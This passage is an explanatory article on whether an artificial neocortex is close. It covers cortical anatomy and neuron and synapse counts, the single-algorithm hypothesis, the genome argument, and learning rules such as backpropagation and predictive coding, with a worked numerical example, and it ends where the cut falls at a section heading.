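# Is an artificial neocortex close? The evidence and the forecasts

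## What the neocortex is and what an artificial one would have to do

The neocortex, found only in mammals, is the six-layered sheet of nerve cells that covers most of the brain's surface. In humans it is central to sight, hearing, touch and voluntary movement, and language and abstract thought depend on it. It makes up about 80 per cent of the brain's mass, according to Stepien, Vaid and Huttner (2021), in *Length of the Neurogenic Period*. Some researchers have long held that engineers will soon build an artificial neocortex. Judging that claim requires some anatomy and a definition of what would count as one.

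### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron collects signals on its branching dendrites and sends its own signal down a long fibre, the axon. This signal is a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second. One cell's spikes all look much alike, so the cell conveys information by when and how often it fires. At a synapse, the junction between an axon and the next cell, an arriving spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell either more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition).

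Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes their strength. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and the rule by which activity produces the change a learning rule. Under one well-studied rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weakens if it fires just after. Synapses also form and disappear. In humans, their density rises steeply for around three years, stays high until puberty and then falls towards the adult level, as Mahon describes in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024). A model with fixed connections would therefore represent a neocortex at only one moment.

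About 70 to 80 per cent of neocortical neurons in placental mammals are pyramidal cells, which excite their targets and carry nearly all long-distance signals. Most of the others are inhibitory cells with short axons, which limit the activity of nearby neurons.

### Layers, areas and columns

The six layers differ in the size, shape and packing of their cells and in their wiring. In a sensory area, much of the input comes from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and arrives in layer 4. Layer 4 passes it up to layers 2 and 3. Pyramidal cells there connect to other cortical areas and send a strong projection down to layer 5. Cells in layers 5 and 6 provide the output to the thalamus, the brainstem and the spinal cord. This description is simplified, and some fibres from the thalamus, for instance, go straight to layers 2 and 3.

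Anatomists divide the neocortex into areas that differ in structure and function. Small-brained mammals have 10 to 15 of these areas, mostly for the senses and movement. According to Mahon's summary, humans may have close to 200, and many of the additional ones are association areas, which combine information from several sources.

A cortical column is a vertical piece of tissue that runs through all the layers and is smaller than an area. Vernon Mountcastle provided the main support for the idea in the 1950s, when he lowered electrodes into the touch area of cats. Neurons along one vertical track responded to stimulation of the skin surface, while those along another responded to deeper stimulation. He estimated that a column is about half a millimetre wide. *The elephant brain in numbers* quotes a figure of about 80,000 neurons under each square millimetre of human cortex, so a round column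 of that width would hold about 16,000.

Researchers dispute whether columns are working units. Mahon cites two cases, which suggest that some columns may be a by-product of how the tissue grows. Most New World monkeys have only rudimentary versions of the columns that separate left-eye from right-eye input in Old World monkeys, yet they see about as well. Chinchillas have the whisker columns known as barrels, although they do not sweep their whiskers to explore. The dispute matters because the column is the natural candidate for a part that engineers could build once and repeat, particularly if the cortical uniformity hypothesis is right that every area runs nearly the same algorithm on different inputs.

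### How large it is

The number of neurons in the human neocortex is known only roughly. One method, stereology, counts cells in sampled slices and scales up. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reports the largest such study, which examined 94 Danish brains and found an average of about 19 billion neurons in women and 23 billion in men, with individuals ranging from 14.7 to 32 billion. A newer method, which dissolves the tissue and counts stained cell nuclei in the resulting suspension, tends to give lower figures. A review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, lists three studies of the whole cerebral cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

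Some of these numbers come from only a few brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that the familiar figure of 86 billion neurons for the whole human brain is based on four male brains. A second group used the same technique on five female brains and got an average of 67 billion. Goriely found no convincing explanation for the difference.

*Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* (Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos, 2013) reports 5.05 million neurons per hemisphere, based on counts in four mice. That total includes the piriform and entorhinal areas, which anatomists usually class with the older cortex. Without those areas, the two hemispheres together have about 8.6 million neurons over 135 square millimetres, roughly the area of a thumbnail.

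Synapse totals are even less certain, because they come from multiplying a density by a volume. The average surface area and thickness in *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* give the human neocortex a volume of about 490 cubic centimetres. At 256 million synapses per cubic millimetre, a density Mahon cites from a comparison of 25 primate species, that makes 125 trillion synapses. The computer model in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses 660 million per cubic millimetre, which gives about 325 trillion. For the mouse, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) includes a direct count of 523 million synapses, detected by software in one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. If the rest of the mouse neocortex has a similar density, it holds roughly 50 billion.

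| Both hemispheres | Human | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10 to 23 billion (averages of different studies) | about 8.6 million |
| Surface | 1,600 to 2,000 cm² | about 1.35 cm² |
| Thickness | about 2.6 mm | about 0.7 mm |
| Synapses | roughly 125 to 325 trillion | roughly 50 billion |

The table's figures for human surface area and thickness come from Stepien and colleagues. The human neocortex is only three or four times as thick as the mouse's, but its area is more than a thousand times as large. A project that succeeded with a mouse neocortex would still have to scale up by a factor of thousands to match the human one.

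### Recognising a cup

Suppose someone reaches into a bag and touches a cup. Pressure on the skin triggers spikes in the finger nerves, which travel through the spinal cord and brainstem to the thalamus, and then to the touch area of the neocortex. The person can't tell much from one contact, since a smooth curve could also belong to a bottle or a lamp, so they move their fingers. Motor areas of the neocortex send the commands, the cerebellum at the back of the brain adjusts the timing, and the basal ganglia, a group of cell clusters beneath the cortex, help select the next movement. Within a second or two, the neocortex combines the curve, rim and handle with the position of the fingers at each contact, and the person recognizes the cup.

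Once the cup is out of the bag, the input starts in the retinas, runs through a different part of the thalamus and reaches the visual area at the back of the head. These signals don't resemble the ones from the fingertips, but the person still recognises the same object, can name it, and expects a handle on the far side even if it is out of sight. The neocortex's main contribution here is to form one usable model of an object from such different inputs, which it had to learn to do.

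Much of this episode involves parts of the brain outside the neocortex. Thirst, which may be why the person reached into the bag, depends on the hypothalamus. The brainstem keeps the neocortex awake and supplies neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter how readily populations of neurons fire and learn. Remembering an hour later where the cup is depends on the hippocampus, which is part of the cerebral cortex but not the neocortex. *The Control of Cortical Folding* places it in a separate division, the archicortex.

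Anyone who builds an artificial neocortex therefore has to replace these other brain structures or do without some of their functions. The artificial neocortex would receive almost no sensory information without a thalamus or a substitute for one. If it had no basal ganglia, hypothalamus or brainstem, it might model an object such as a cup very well but have little to make it reach for one.

### Three meanings of "artificial neocortex"

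People who say an artificial neocortex is close may mean any of three things. A tissue copy is a model that reproduces the cells, connections and dynamics of real cortex. An algorithm copy is a machine that learns by the same principles as cortex, whatever it is made of. A functional match is a machine that does what cortex does, by any method.

An example from Zanichelli and colleagues shows how much the first and the last can differ. A language model trained on one person's diary will learn the statistical patterns of the text well enough to imitate the writer's style and opinions. If it is asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. A faithful copy of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. More training on the same diary would not remove this difference, because a diary contains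 far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

In their terms, taken from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, the diary model is a simulation because it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing what goes on inside. An emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces the internal causes, at a stated level of detail. That level determines what an emulation is claimed to reproduce. One emulation might treat each neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, while another might model the ion channels in every stretch of dendrite. Neuroscientists call almost any computer run of model neurons a simulation, so a project's name does not show whether it is a simulation or an emulation in this stricter sense.

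A tissue copy has to be an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues score models on seven dimensions: how accurate the connections are, what share of the neurons is included, how many cell types there are, how much plasticity there is, how detailed each neuron is, which neuromodulators are included, and how finely the model resolves time. They call a model "whole brain" only if it has at least 90 per cent of the neurons. A model that meets the minimum on these scales is still only a candidate, since it can have all the right kinds of parts and behave wrongly.

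Success therefore needs a second test, against living tissue. Researchers would give the model the same input that an animal received and compare the model's spikes with recordings from the animal that were not used to fit it. They would then disrupt both, for instance by silencing one type of inhibitory cell, and check that the animal and the model change in the same way. This step matters most, because a model can predict ordinary activity without reproducing the mechanisms behind it. In the cup example, a successful tissue copy of the touch and visual areas would turn recorded signals from the thalamus into the right spikes in the right cells, and its synapses would change afterwards as the animal's do.

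An algorithm copy could ignore most of that detail. It might run on ordinary chips and contain nothing that looks like a pyramidal cell, but it must learn the way cortex does. This makes it the hardest of the three to test, because neuroscientists have not agreed what the learning rule of the neocortex is. Experiments on animals would have to show that cortex follows the proposed principles, and a machine built on those principles would have to learn as cortex does, from a similar amount of experience. For example, after handling an unfamiliar cup for a minute, the machine should recognise the cup by sight and still remember what it knew about bottles. A machine that did all this with a rule that brains do not use would not be an algorithm copy.

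Testing for a functional match requires only a list of tasks that depend on the neocortex and a comparison with people or animals on each one. The result depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. Recognising cups in photographs, finding a cup by touch in a bag and planning a tea party all draw on the neocortex, but a machine can do the first without being able to do the second.

The three also differ in whether achieving one would achieve the others. A complete tissue copy of a human neocortex, with working plasticity and suitable substitutes for the brain structures it works with, should achieve the other two, even if its builders never understood how it learned. A functional match achieves neither of the others. A perfect tissue copy of a mouse neocortex would be a major achievement for neuroscience, but it could not read a sentence.

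Tests of this kind are not yet standard even in brain emulation, where researchers lack agreed criteria for judging a model, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out. Forecasts of an artificial neocortex are often even vaguer. A date alone is of little use when it could refer to a mouse or a human neocortex, and to a copy of the cells or a program that passes exams. Whether an artificial neocortex is close therefore depends on which of these is meant and how it would be tested.

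## Theory: whether the neocortex runs one algorithm simple enough to copy

The argument that an artificial neocortex is near is mostly about the algorithm copy. Nobody could place more than a hundred trillion synapses by hand. But if a learning procedure produces those synapses, and the procedure fits in a few pages of code, engineers could write the code and let the machine do the rest. The argument has four steps:

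1. Intelligence resides mainly in the neocortex.
2. All areas of the neocortex run nearly the same algorithm on different inputs.
3. The complexity of an adult neocortex lies in what it has learned, and the learning algorithm itself is simple.
4. Researchers therefore have only one short algorithm left to find.

The best-known advocate of the single-algorithm theory is Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer and later founded the brain-research company Numenta. In *On Intelligence* (2004) and *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he separates the "new brain", meaning the neocortex, from the "old brain", meaning everything else. He grants that the old brain is very complicated but thinks builders of intelligent machines can ignore it. He gives several reasons to believe in a single algorithm. The circuitry looks much the same in visual, touch and language areas. The human neocortex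 expanded within a few million years, which was long enough for more of the same circuitry to evolve but probably too short for many new kinds. And people can learn to program computers, which none of their ancestors needed to do. Hawkins claims only to have a framework for the algorithm, with many details missing. He also accepts that areas vary, and says the issue is how much they have in common.

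Steven Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, defends a more careful version. Byrnes is a physicist who now works on the safety of brain-like AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that uses the main learning principles of the human brain. His central idea is that some brain structures "learn from scratch", which means their output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning. He includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum, most of the basal ganglia and some smaller structures. He calls these the learning subsystem and estimates that they make up over 90 per cent of the human brain. The hypothalamus and brainstem form a separate steering subsystem, which contains innate reflexes and supplies the rewards that guide learning elsewhere.

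Byrnes also believes in cortical uniformity, but learning from scratch does not depend on it. By his definition, a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still learn from scratch. Someone could therefore accept the third step of the argument but reject the second, and conclude that engineers still have an enormous amount to copy.

### Old brain and new brain

Hawkins's talk of an old brain annoys many neuroscientists because it recalls Paul MacLean's "triune brain" of the 1960s, in which a mammalian layer sits on a reptilian core. MacLean's history is wrong, since birds and reptiles have a pallium, which develops from the same embryonic region as the neocortex, and the ancestor of all vertebrates already had both a pallium and a hypothalamus. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review article that has not been peer-reviewed, Chen and Macosko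 (2026) adopt the division into learning and steering structures but base it on what the structures compute, because both kinds are ancient. Even the fruit fly has a learning structure, the mushroom body.

Crows and parrots are a harder case for the first step. They solve difficult problems without a six-layered sheet, so intelligence can't depend on the sheet itself. Byrnes replies that the bird pallium probably runs a similar algorithm with its neurons arranged differently. He points out that the telencephalon, which is mostly pallium and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 77 per cent in some parrots, 45 per cent in crocodiles and 22 per cent in frogs. If he is right, flexible behaviour requires a large learning structure, and the neocortex is the mammalian version of one. This doesn't weaken the case for copying the algorithm, which never required reproducing the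 six layers.

Hawkins's omission of the cerebellum is more likely to be serious. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, it grew along with the neocortex in human evolution, and it contributes to language and thought as well as movement. Byrnes includes it, which means there is a second algorithm to find.

### Whether the areas are built alike

Vernon Mountcastle proposed a common cortical algorithm in 1978. He reasoned that if the visual and auditory areas have much the same structure, they probably do the same thing to their inputs, and the visual area is visual only because it receives signals from the eyes. Two years later, A. J. Rockel and colleagues published what looked like striking support. They counted the neurons in a narrow strip through the full depth of the cortex, in several areas and five species from mouse to human, and got about 110 almost every time. The exception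 was the primary visual area of primates, which had more than twice as many.

The count has not held up well. In 2008 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varied about threefold between primate species. By then, belief in the repeating column no longer depended on the count. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (Schierwagen, 2018) describes how many experimenters and theorists came to treat the column more or less as fact, and how large simulation projects then adopted it as their building block.

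Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed fifty years of research and concluded that the column "may have no function". Their earlier work on squirrel monkeys helps explain that conclusion. The columns for the left and right eye are clear in some individuals and nearly absent in others, and most New World monkeys manage almost without them. Rodents also lack the columns that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in cats, where neighbouring cells prefer edges of the same tilt (NeuWrite West, *Splitting the Column*). Mice have cells that prefer particular tilts, but cells with different preferences are mixed together. Part of the confusion comes from the word "column" itself. A passage quoted in *Confusing cortical columns*, a discussion on Numenta's forum, lists definitions based on cell arrangement, connections, staining, gene activity and response, and the resulting "columns"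 differ dramatically in size and composition.

This weakens the case for building one column and copying it, but it weakens the case for a common algorithm much less. An algorithm depends on which kinds of cells connect to which, and the same pattern of connections could extend across the cortical sheet without boundaries between units.

For that reason, much of the interest moved from columns to circuits. In 1989 Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge proposed a "canonical microcircuit", a basic wiring pattern that they thought might recur throughout the neocortex. They recorded from inside single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while applying a brief electrical pulse to the incoming fibres. The pulse briefly excited the neurons, then inhibited them for a long period. They reproduced this response with a model of only three interacting groups: pyramidal cells in the upper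 layers, pyramidal cells in the lower layers, and inhibitory cells. Most of the excitation in the model came from other cortical cells, so the circuit mainly amplifies and reshapes a weak input from the thalamus.

The microcircuit is a useful summary of how signals flow, but the evidence for it came from one area of one species. It also doesn't describe how connections change with experience, which is what someone copying the algorithm would most need to know. Two areas could have the same microcircuit but learn by different rules.

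Areas of the neocortex differ visibly under a microscope. In primates, layer 4 is thick and subdivided in the primary visual area but hard to find in the motor area. Areas also differ in their cell types. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute sorted nearly 24,000 cells from two distant areas of mouse cortex into 133 types, based on which genes were active in them. Almost all the inhibitory types occurred in both areas, but most of the excitatory types occurred in only one.

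Whether that counts against uniformity depends on how large the differences are compared with those in the rest of the brain. Chen and Macosko summarise newer atlases of the whole mouse brain, which show that cell types are most diverse in the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep structures, where most small clusters of cells have types of their own. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat largely the same types with modest local variations. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the most diverse region, and one estimate suggested it had as many as 1,000 cell types.

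Chen and Macosko express this as a power law, in which the number of cell types in a region grows as *N*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *N* is its number of neurons. The exponent *a* is above 1 in steering structures and below 1 in learning structures. A learning structure with twice as many neurons therefore has much less than twice as many cell types. They compare the variation between cortical areas to hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that an engineer adjusts without rewriting the program.

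The cell counts are probably the best recent evidence for uniformity, but they can't settle it, because gene activity shows what a cell is made of and the algorithm has to be inferred from that. Byrnes adds an argument based on anatomy, which changes in small steps between the six-layered neocortex and the simpler three-layered cortex next to it. There are useful intermediate programs between two settings of a single learning program, but not between a program that sorts a list and one that solves logic puzzles. The gradual change therefore makes wholly unrelated algorithms unlikely. It doesn't show how much the settings matter, and in machine learning a bad choice of settings can stop a network from learning.

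### Rewired ferrets and blind readers

If one algorithm runs throughout the neocortex, an area that receives unusual input should learn to handle it. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in newborn ferrets. The researchers cut off the auditory part of the thalamus from its normal sound input and removed some of the usual targets of fibres from the retina. The fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relayed visual signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets were adults, many neurons in their auditory cortex responded to edges of a particular tilt, and neighbouring neurons tended to respond to similar tilts, much as in a normal ferret's visual cortex.

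The group also tested what the animals experienced, as far as behavior could show it. They rewired one hemisphere of each ferret's brain and trained the ferrets through the normal hemisphere to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When they then showed a light that only the rewired hemisphere could detect, the ferrets went to the spout for lights.

This is the most impressive experiment on the uniformity side, but it has limits. The map of tilts in the rewired cortex was less orderly than a normal one, and the animals saw less sharply through it. They also had the surgery when their brains were very immature. A sceptic could explain the same result by supposing that cortical tissue contains several innate programs and that early input selects one, much as chemical signals turn identical stem cells into different tissues.

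The human evidence comes from blind people. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues scanned people blind from an early age as they read Braille, and found activity in the primary visual area. A scan can't show whether that activity helps with reading, so a year later Leonardo Cohen and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the back of blind readers' heads. The pulses caused them to make mistakes. Pulses to the same region had little effect on sighted people feeling raised letters.

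In their 2023 article *Against Cortical Reorganisation*, Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute the usual interpretation of ten classic studies of the brain's supposed ability to reassign its areas. They accept that people adapt, but argue that the areas did not acquire new functions and that the studies instead show latent abilities present since birth, as the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023) explains. For example, after a monkey loses a finger, the cortex for that finger responds to touches on the neighbouring fingers, which looks like a takeover. But Makin's group found that in healthy volunteers, the region for the index finger already carried information about the other fingers. Amputation may only make those weaker signals easier to detect.

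This is a serious objection to the evidence from blind readers. The visual area may always have received some touch signals, and may analyse shape whichever sense the signals come from. It would then still be analysing shape, only from touch instead of sight, which is no evidence that it could have learned speech or planning equally well.

The ferret results are harder to explain this way, because a normal auditory cortex gets no input from the retina that surgery could unmask. The auditory cortex could already have had a latent ability to detect edges, since a sound that slides from low to high pitch moves across the auditory map much as an edge moves across the retina. But two areas that have the same latent ability and apply it to whatever input arrives would be close to what Mountcastle proposed. The experiments together are good evidence that the *sensory* areas share a method. Nobody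 has done anything comparable for the areas behind language or long-range planning, which matter most to people who want a machine to think.

### The argument from the genome

Another argument for a simple algorithm starts from the size of the human genome. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, or two bits, so the total is at most 6.2 billion bits, roughly 775 megabytes. The previous section put the number of synapses in a human neocortex at 125 trillion or more. To name one target among, say, 16 billion neurons takes log<sub>2</sub>(16 billion), or about 34 bits. A full wiring list would therefore need

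125 trillion × 34 bits ≈ 4.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits,

almost 700,000 times what the genome can hold. Most connections are local, which makes the list shorter. If every synapse had to pick only from the 16,000 or so neurons in a column half a millimetre wide, 14 bits would do, and the list would still be about 280,000 times too long.

So the genome can't contain the wiring of an adult neocortex, and must instead contain rules from which the wiring develops, influenced by chance and experience. This explains how the neocortex could grow so fast in evolution. Chen and Macosko point out that a longer period of cell division in the embryo produces more cortex from the same instructions, and they cite a doubling in size relative to chimpanzees over six million years.

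People sometimes draw conclusions that the argument doesn't support. An algorithm that fits within 775 megabytes could still be complex, since the code that defines and trains an artificial network can take up less than one megabyte. Even if only a tenth of the genome does anything useful, that tenth could hold a very elaborate algorithm. The argument also doesn't rule out innate knowledge. The same genome builds the brainstem circuit for swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing without the infant having to learn it. It can do so because a short rule, such as "cells of type A connect to cells of type B", produces precise results.

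Rules of that kind need distinct cell types to refer to. The atlases show that the cortex has few types for its number of neurons, so it has less scope for specialized circuits than the hypothalamus does. This again supports uniformity, because it suggests that the genome devotes little of its space to cortical content, and it is a better argument for that than the size of the genome alone.

### How much the neocortex has to learn

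Byrnes illustrates the third step with a story in which aliens drop a trained image classifier on a world that has never heard of machine learning. Most of the scientists there start an endless catalogue of its parts, such as a detector for corners and another for red circles on green backgrounds. A few work out that somebody made it by adjusting a network to fit labelled pictures. Both groups are right, but only the second is close to being able to build another one. Byrnes thinks neuroscientists have put nearly all their effort into the same kind of catalogue.

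Machine learning shows that one design can learn many different tasks. Engineers train the transformer, a single network design, to produce text, images, music or commands for a robot, and the resulting models differ mainly because of their training data. This doesn't show that the brain works the same way. The most direct evidence on that would come from animals that have not yet had a chance to learn.

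That evidence is mixed. Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens in cylinders painted with stripes of a single orientation. They later found hardly any cells in the visual cortex that responded to stripes at right angles to those the kittens had seen, so experience clearly shapes what the cells detect. Yet Hubel and Wiesel had found some cells with a preferred orientation in very young kittens that had never seen patterns. Defenders of learning from scratch reply that waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open and could train the cortex in advance. Disrupting these waves does leave the visual cortex disordered. The two sides therefore disagree partly about where to draw the line between development and learning.

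Newborn behaviour is another test, because if the neocortex starts out useless, other structures must produce everything that a newborn does well. John Morton and Mark Johnson concluded in 1991 that newborns' perception and movement depend mainly on structures below the cortex. Byrnes reports that Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, cites their work in support of a cortex that learns from scratch. He lists two groups as opponents of this view: evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and Joshua Tenenbaum's school of cognitive science. Both groups can point to infants a few months old, who look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another. Supporters of learning from scratch answer that infants have already had a lot of practice by that age.

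An intermediate position seems most likely. A learning system can start without any knowledge of objects and still have a structure that makes objects easy to learn. For example, some image-recognition networks check for the same small pattern at every position in a picture. Their connections start out random, but their design builds in the assumption that position doesn't change what a thing is. If the neocortex has many such assumptions, "simple algorithm" is a misleading description, because engineers must discover and copy each one.

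### What the neocortex gets from other structures

Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which doesn't supply a motive to go anywhere. Byrnes agrees, and considers this lack of motive the main reason why a neocortex is not enough. In the earlier example of the cup in the bag, thirst supplies the motive, but the brain must also learn that reaching is worthwhile because it leads to the cup and then to a drink. Byrnes thinks the basal ganglia do much of this by attaching a value to patterns of cortical activity, without any information about what the patterns mean. He makes the same point with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns board games through trial and error. If its programmers set every reward to zero, it would make random moves for ever.

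The thalamus relays sensory input and also carries messages between cortical areas. Byrnes regards it as largely a part of the cortical algorithm. If he is right, researchers who study only the cortex will miss some of that algorithm.

An engineer can leave out most innate drives, such as the one for swallowing, because a machine doesn't need them. But some may be necessary for learning itself. Byrnes expects that a brain-like machine would need something like curiosity, at least early on, and perhaps an innate pull towards faces and speech, without which it might attend to irrelevant things such as the shapes of clouds. Nobody knows how many such drives are needed, but Adam Marblestone suspects in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that evolution has built many highly specific cost functions. Each defines what counts as an error for some part of the cortex, so that an animal learns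 exactly what its way of life requires. Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, a copy of its algorithm would need these cost functions too, and they would be in the structures where the atlases find the most diversity.

### Why a short algorithm could take long to find

An algorithm's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to discover. A 1,000-bit program fits in a line or two of text, but there are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of that length, a number with 302 digits. Nobody can search through them all, so researchers depend on clues. Most of what they can record in an adult brain, however, reflects a lifetime of learning. Working out the algorithm from those recordings is as if Byrnes's scientists had to infer the training method from the corner detectors.

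A correct cortical algorithm could look unimpressive because the machine running it is too small or has the wrong rewards. Researchers took decades to recognize the value of backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, even though it is simple. It applies the chain rule from calculus and takes a few lines to write down. Frank Rosenblatt described his perceptron, an early learning network, in 1958. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams persuaded the field only in 1986 that backpropagation could train networks with several layers, although others had worked out versions of it earlier. Researchers then needed about 25 more years, with faster computers and larger datasets, to see how much it could do.

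Schierwagen goes further and argues that the search must fail. Reverse engineering, he says, means taking a system apart, finding out what each part does, and assuming that the abilities of the parts add up to those of the whole. This works when the parts interact weakly. But the parts of a brain evolved together and affect one another strongly, so a column studied in isolation differs from a column in a working brain. In his view, better data and faster computers won't help, because the method is wrong for this kind of system.

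The objection is strong against projects that treat the column as a module with a fixed function, but it doesn't prove that nobody can copy the algorithm. The parts of a trained artificial network also interact strongly, and often nobody can say what any single unit does. An engineer who knows the training procedure can still produce another such network without understanding any of the units. Nobody yet knows the procedure for the neocortex. If the neocortex is uniform, whoever works out the procedure for one area will have done much of the work for the others, but uniformity doesn't indicate how long the first area will take.

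## Experiments on learning rules the neocortex might use

Suppose the person reaching into the bag expects a cup and pulls out a bowl. Cells in several cortical areas contributed to the mistake, each through thousands of synapses. To avoid repeating it, some of those synapses should strengthen, some should weaken, and most should stay as they are. Working out how each synapse should change, if at all, is the credit assignment problem. A learning rule for the neocortex has to solve it with signals physically present at each synapse, and building an algorithm copy requires that rule.

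In 1949 Donald Hebb made the best-known early proposal, that a synapse strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together. Both signals are available at the synapse, but neither contains any information about mistakes. Later models add a third factor, usually a chemical such as dopamine that spreads through the tissue after a success or a surprise and changes whichever synapses were recently active. This works in small networks. But the same chemical reaches huge numbers of synapses, most of which had nothing to do with the outcome, and it acts slowly and imprecisely, as *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) points out. Larger networks need more trials before the useful changes stand out from the accidental ones.

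### Why backpropagation is hard to fit into a brain

Backpropagation gives every cell an error of its own. At the output, the error is the target minus the result. The computer then works back one layer at a time:

error of a cell = slope of its response × sum of (weight × error) over the cells it sends signals to

Each incoming synapse changes in proportion to this error times the activity of the sending cell.

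The best-known objection to backpropagation as a model of learning in the brain is the weight transport problem, which Stephen Grossberg named in 1987. Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same weights that carry signals forwards. Axons carry spikes in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of synapses for the errors, with matching strengths, and nobody knows of a mechanism that copies strength from one synapse to another. Timing is also a problem, because the error reaches a cell after the activity that caused it, when the cell may already be responding to something else. For tasks that unfold over time, a computer stores the whole sequence and runs through it in reverse, which neurons can't do. Neurons would also need a way to represent negative errors, since firing rates can't go below zero.

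Few neuroscientists believe that the cortex literally runs backpropagation, but they disagree about whether it does something close. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the backward weights with fixed random ones, and their network still learned because its forward weights gradually became similar to the random ones. In later tests, this method performed poorly in deeper networks and on harder tasks. Some groups have found that the backward weights mainly need the right sign, and others have used random noise in the cells' activity to estimate the forward weights. In 2020 Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and three co-authors argued that the cortex could approximate backpropagation by letting feedback alter the activity of cells and learning from the difference. Adam Marblestone and two colleagues had suggested in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that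 the physiology of neurons might instead support ways of assigning credit that machine learning researchers had never thought of.

### Predictive coding

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed in 1999 that each level of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the level below and receives only the errors in return. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that nearly the same equations could train an ordinary image classifier. Classifiers usually run the predictions the other way, from the image towards the label, so that each layer predicts the next one. With *x* for the activity of a layer, *W* for the weights coming into it and *f* for the cells' response, the equations are:

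- Prediction: *μ*<sub>*l*</sub> = *W*<sub>*l*</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>*l*−1</sub>)
- Error: *ε*<sub>*l*</sub> = *x*<sub>*l*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*l*</sub>
- Energy: *E* = ½ Σ *ε*<sub>*l*</sub>², summed over all layers
- Update of activity: Δ*x*<sub>*l*</sub> = *α* [−*ε*<sub>*l*</sub> + *f*′(*x*<sub>*l*</sub>) *W*<sub>*l*+1</sub><sup>T</sup> *ε*<sub>*l*+1</sub>]
- Update of weights: Δ*W*<sub>*l*</sub> = *η* *ε*<sub>*l*</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>*l*−1</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

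Here *α* and *η* are step sizes, *f*′ is the slope of the response, and T means the weights apply in the backward direction. To train on one example, the network first holds the output at the correct answer and adjusts the activities until the energy stops falling. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the energy further.

The smallest useful network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Let the response be *f*(*x*) = *x*, the input 1, the first weight 1 and the second weight 0.5. The hidden unit starts at 1 and predicts an output of 0.5. The correct output is 1, so the output error is 0.5. With *α* = 0.5, the first update adds 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.125 to the hidden unit. Repeating the calculation gives:

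| Step | Hidden activity | Hidden error | Output error | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.438 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 1.172 | 0.172 | 0.414 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 1.189 | 0.189 | 0.405 | 0.100 |
| Settled | 1.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.100 |

Part of the output error has moved to the hidden unit, where it can change the first synapse. With *η* = 0.5, the first weight grows by 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1, to 1.1. The second grows by 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.24, to 0.74. Given the same input again, the network produces 1.1 × 0.74 = 0.81, much closer to 1 than before.

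Backpropagation would have given errors of 0.5 at the output and 0.25 at the hidden unit, so predictive coding's errors are in the same ratio but four-fifths of the size. A variant called equilibrium propagation nearly removes that difference by leaving the output free and pulling it only weakly towards the answer, which researchers call nudging. If the pull has a strength of 0.01, the errors settle at about 0.005 and 0.0025, and dividing them by 0.01 gives backpropagation's values almost exactly.

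The theory appeals to neuroscientists because every synapse in the example changes according to the activity and error next to it. But the hidden unit's update uses the second weight in the backward direction, so predictive coding still has a weight transport problem. The input must also stay constant while the activities settle, and real sensory input rarely does. One proposed remedy for this, latent equilibrium, uses model neurons that respond partly to how fast their voltage is changing. They act slightly ahead of their input, which cancels the delay from settling.

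### Errors in dendrites and bursts

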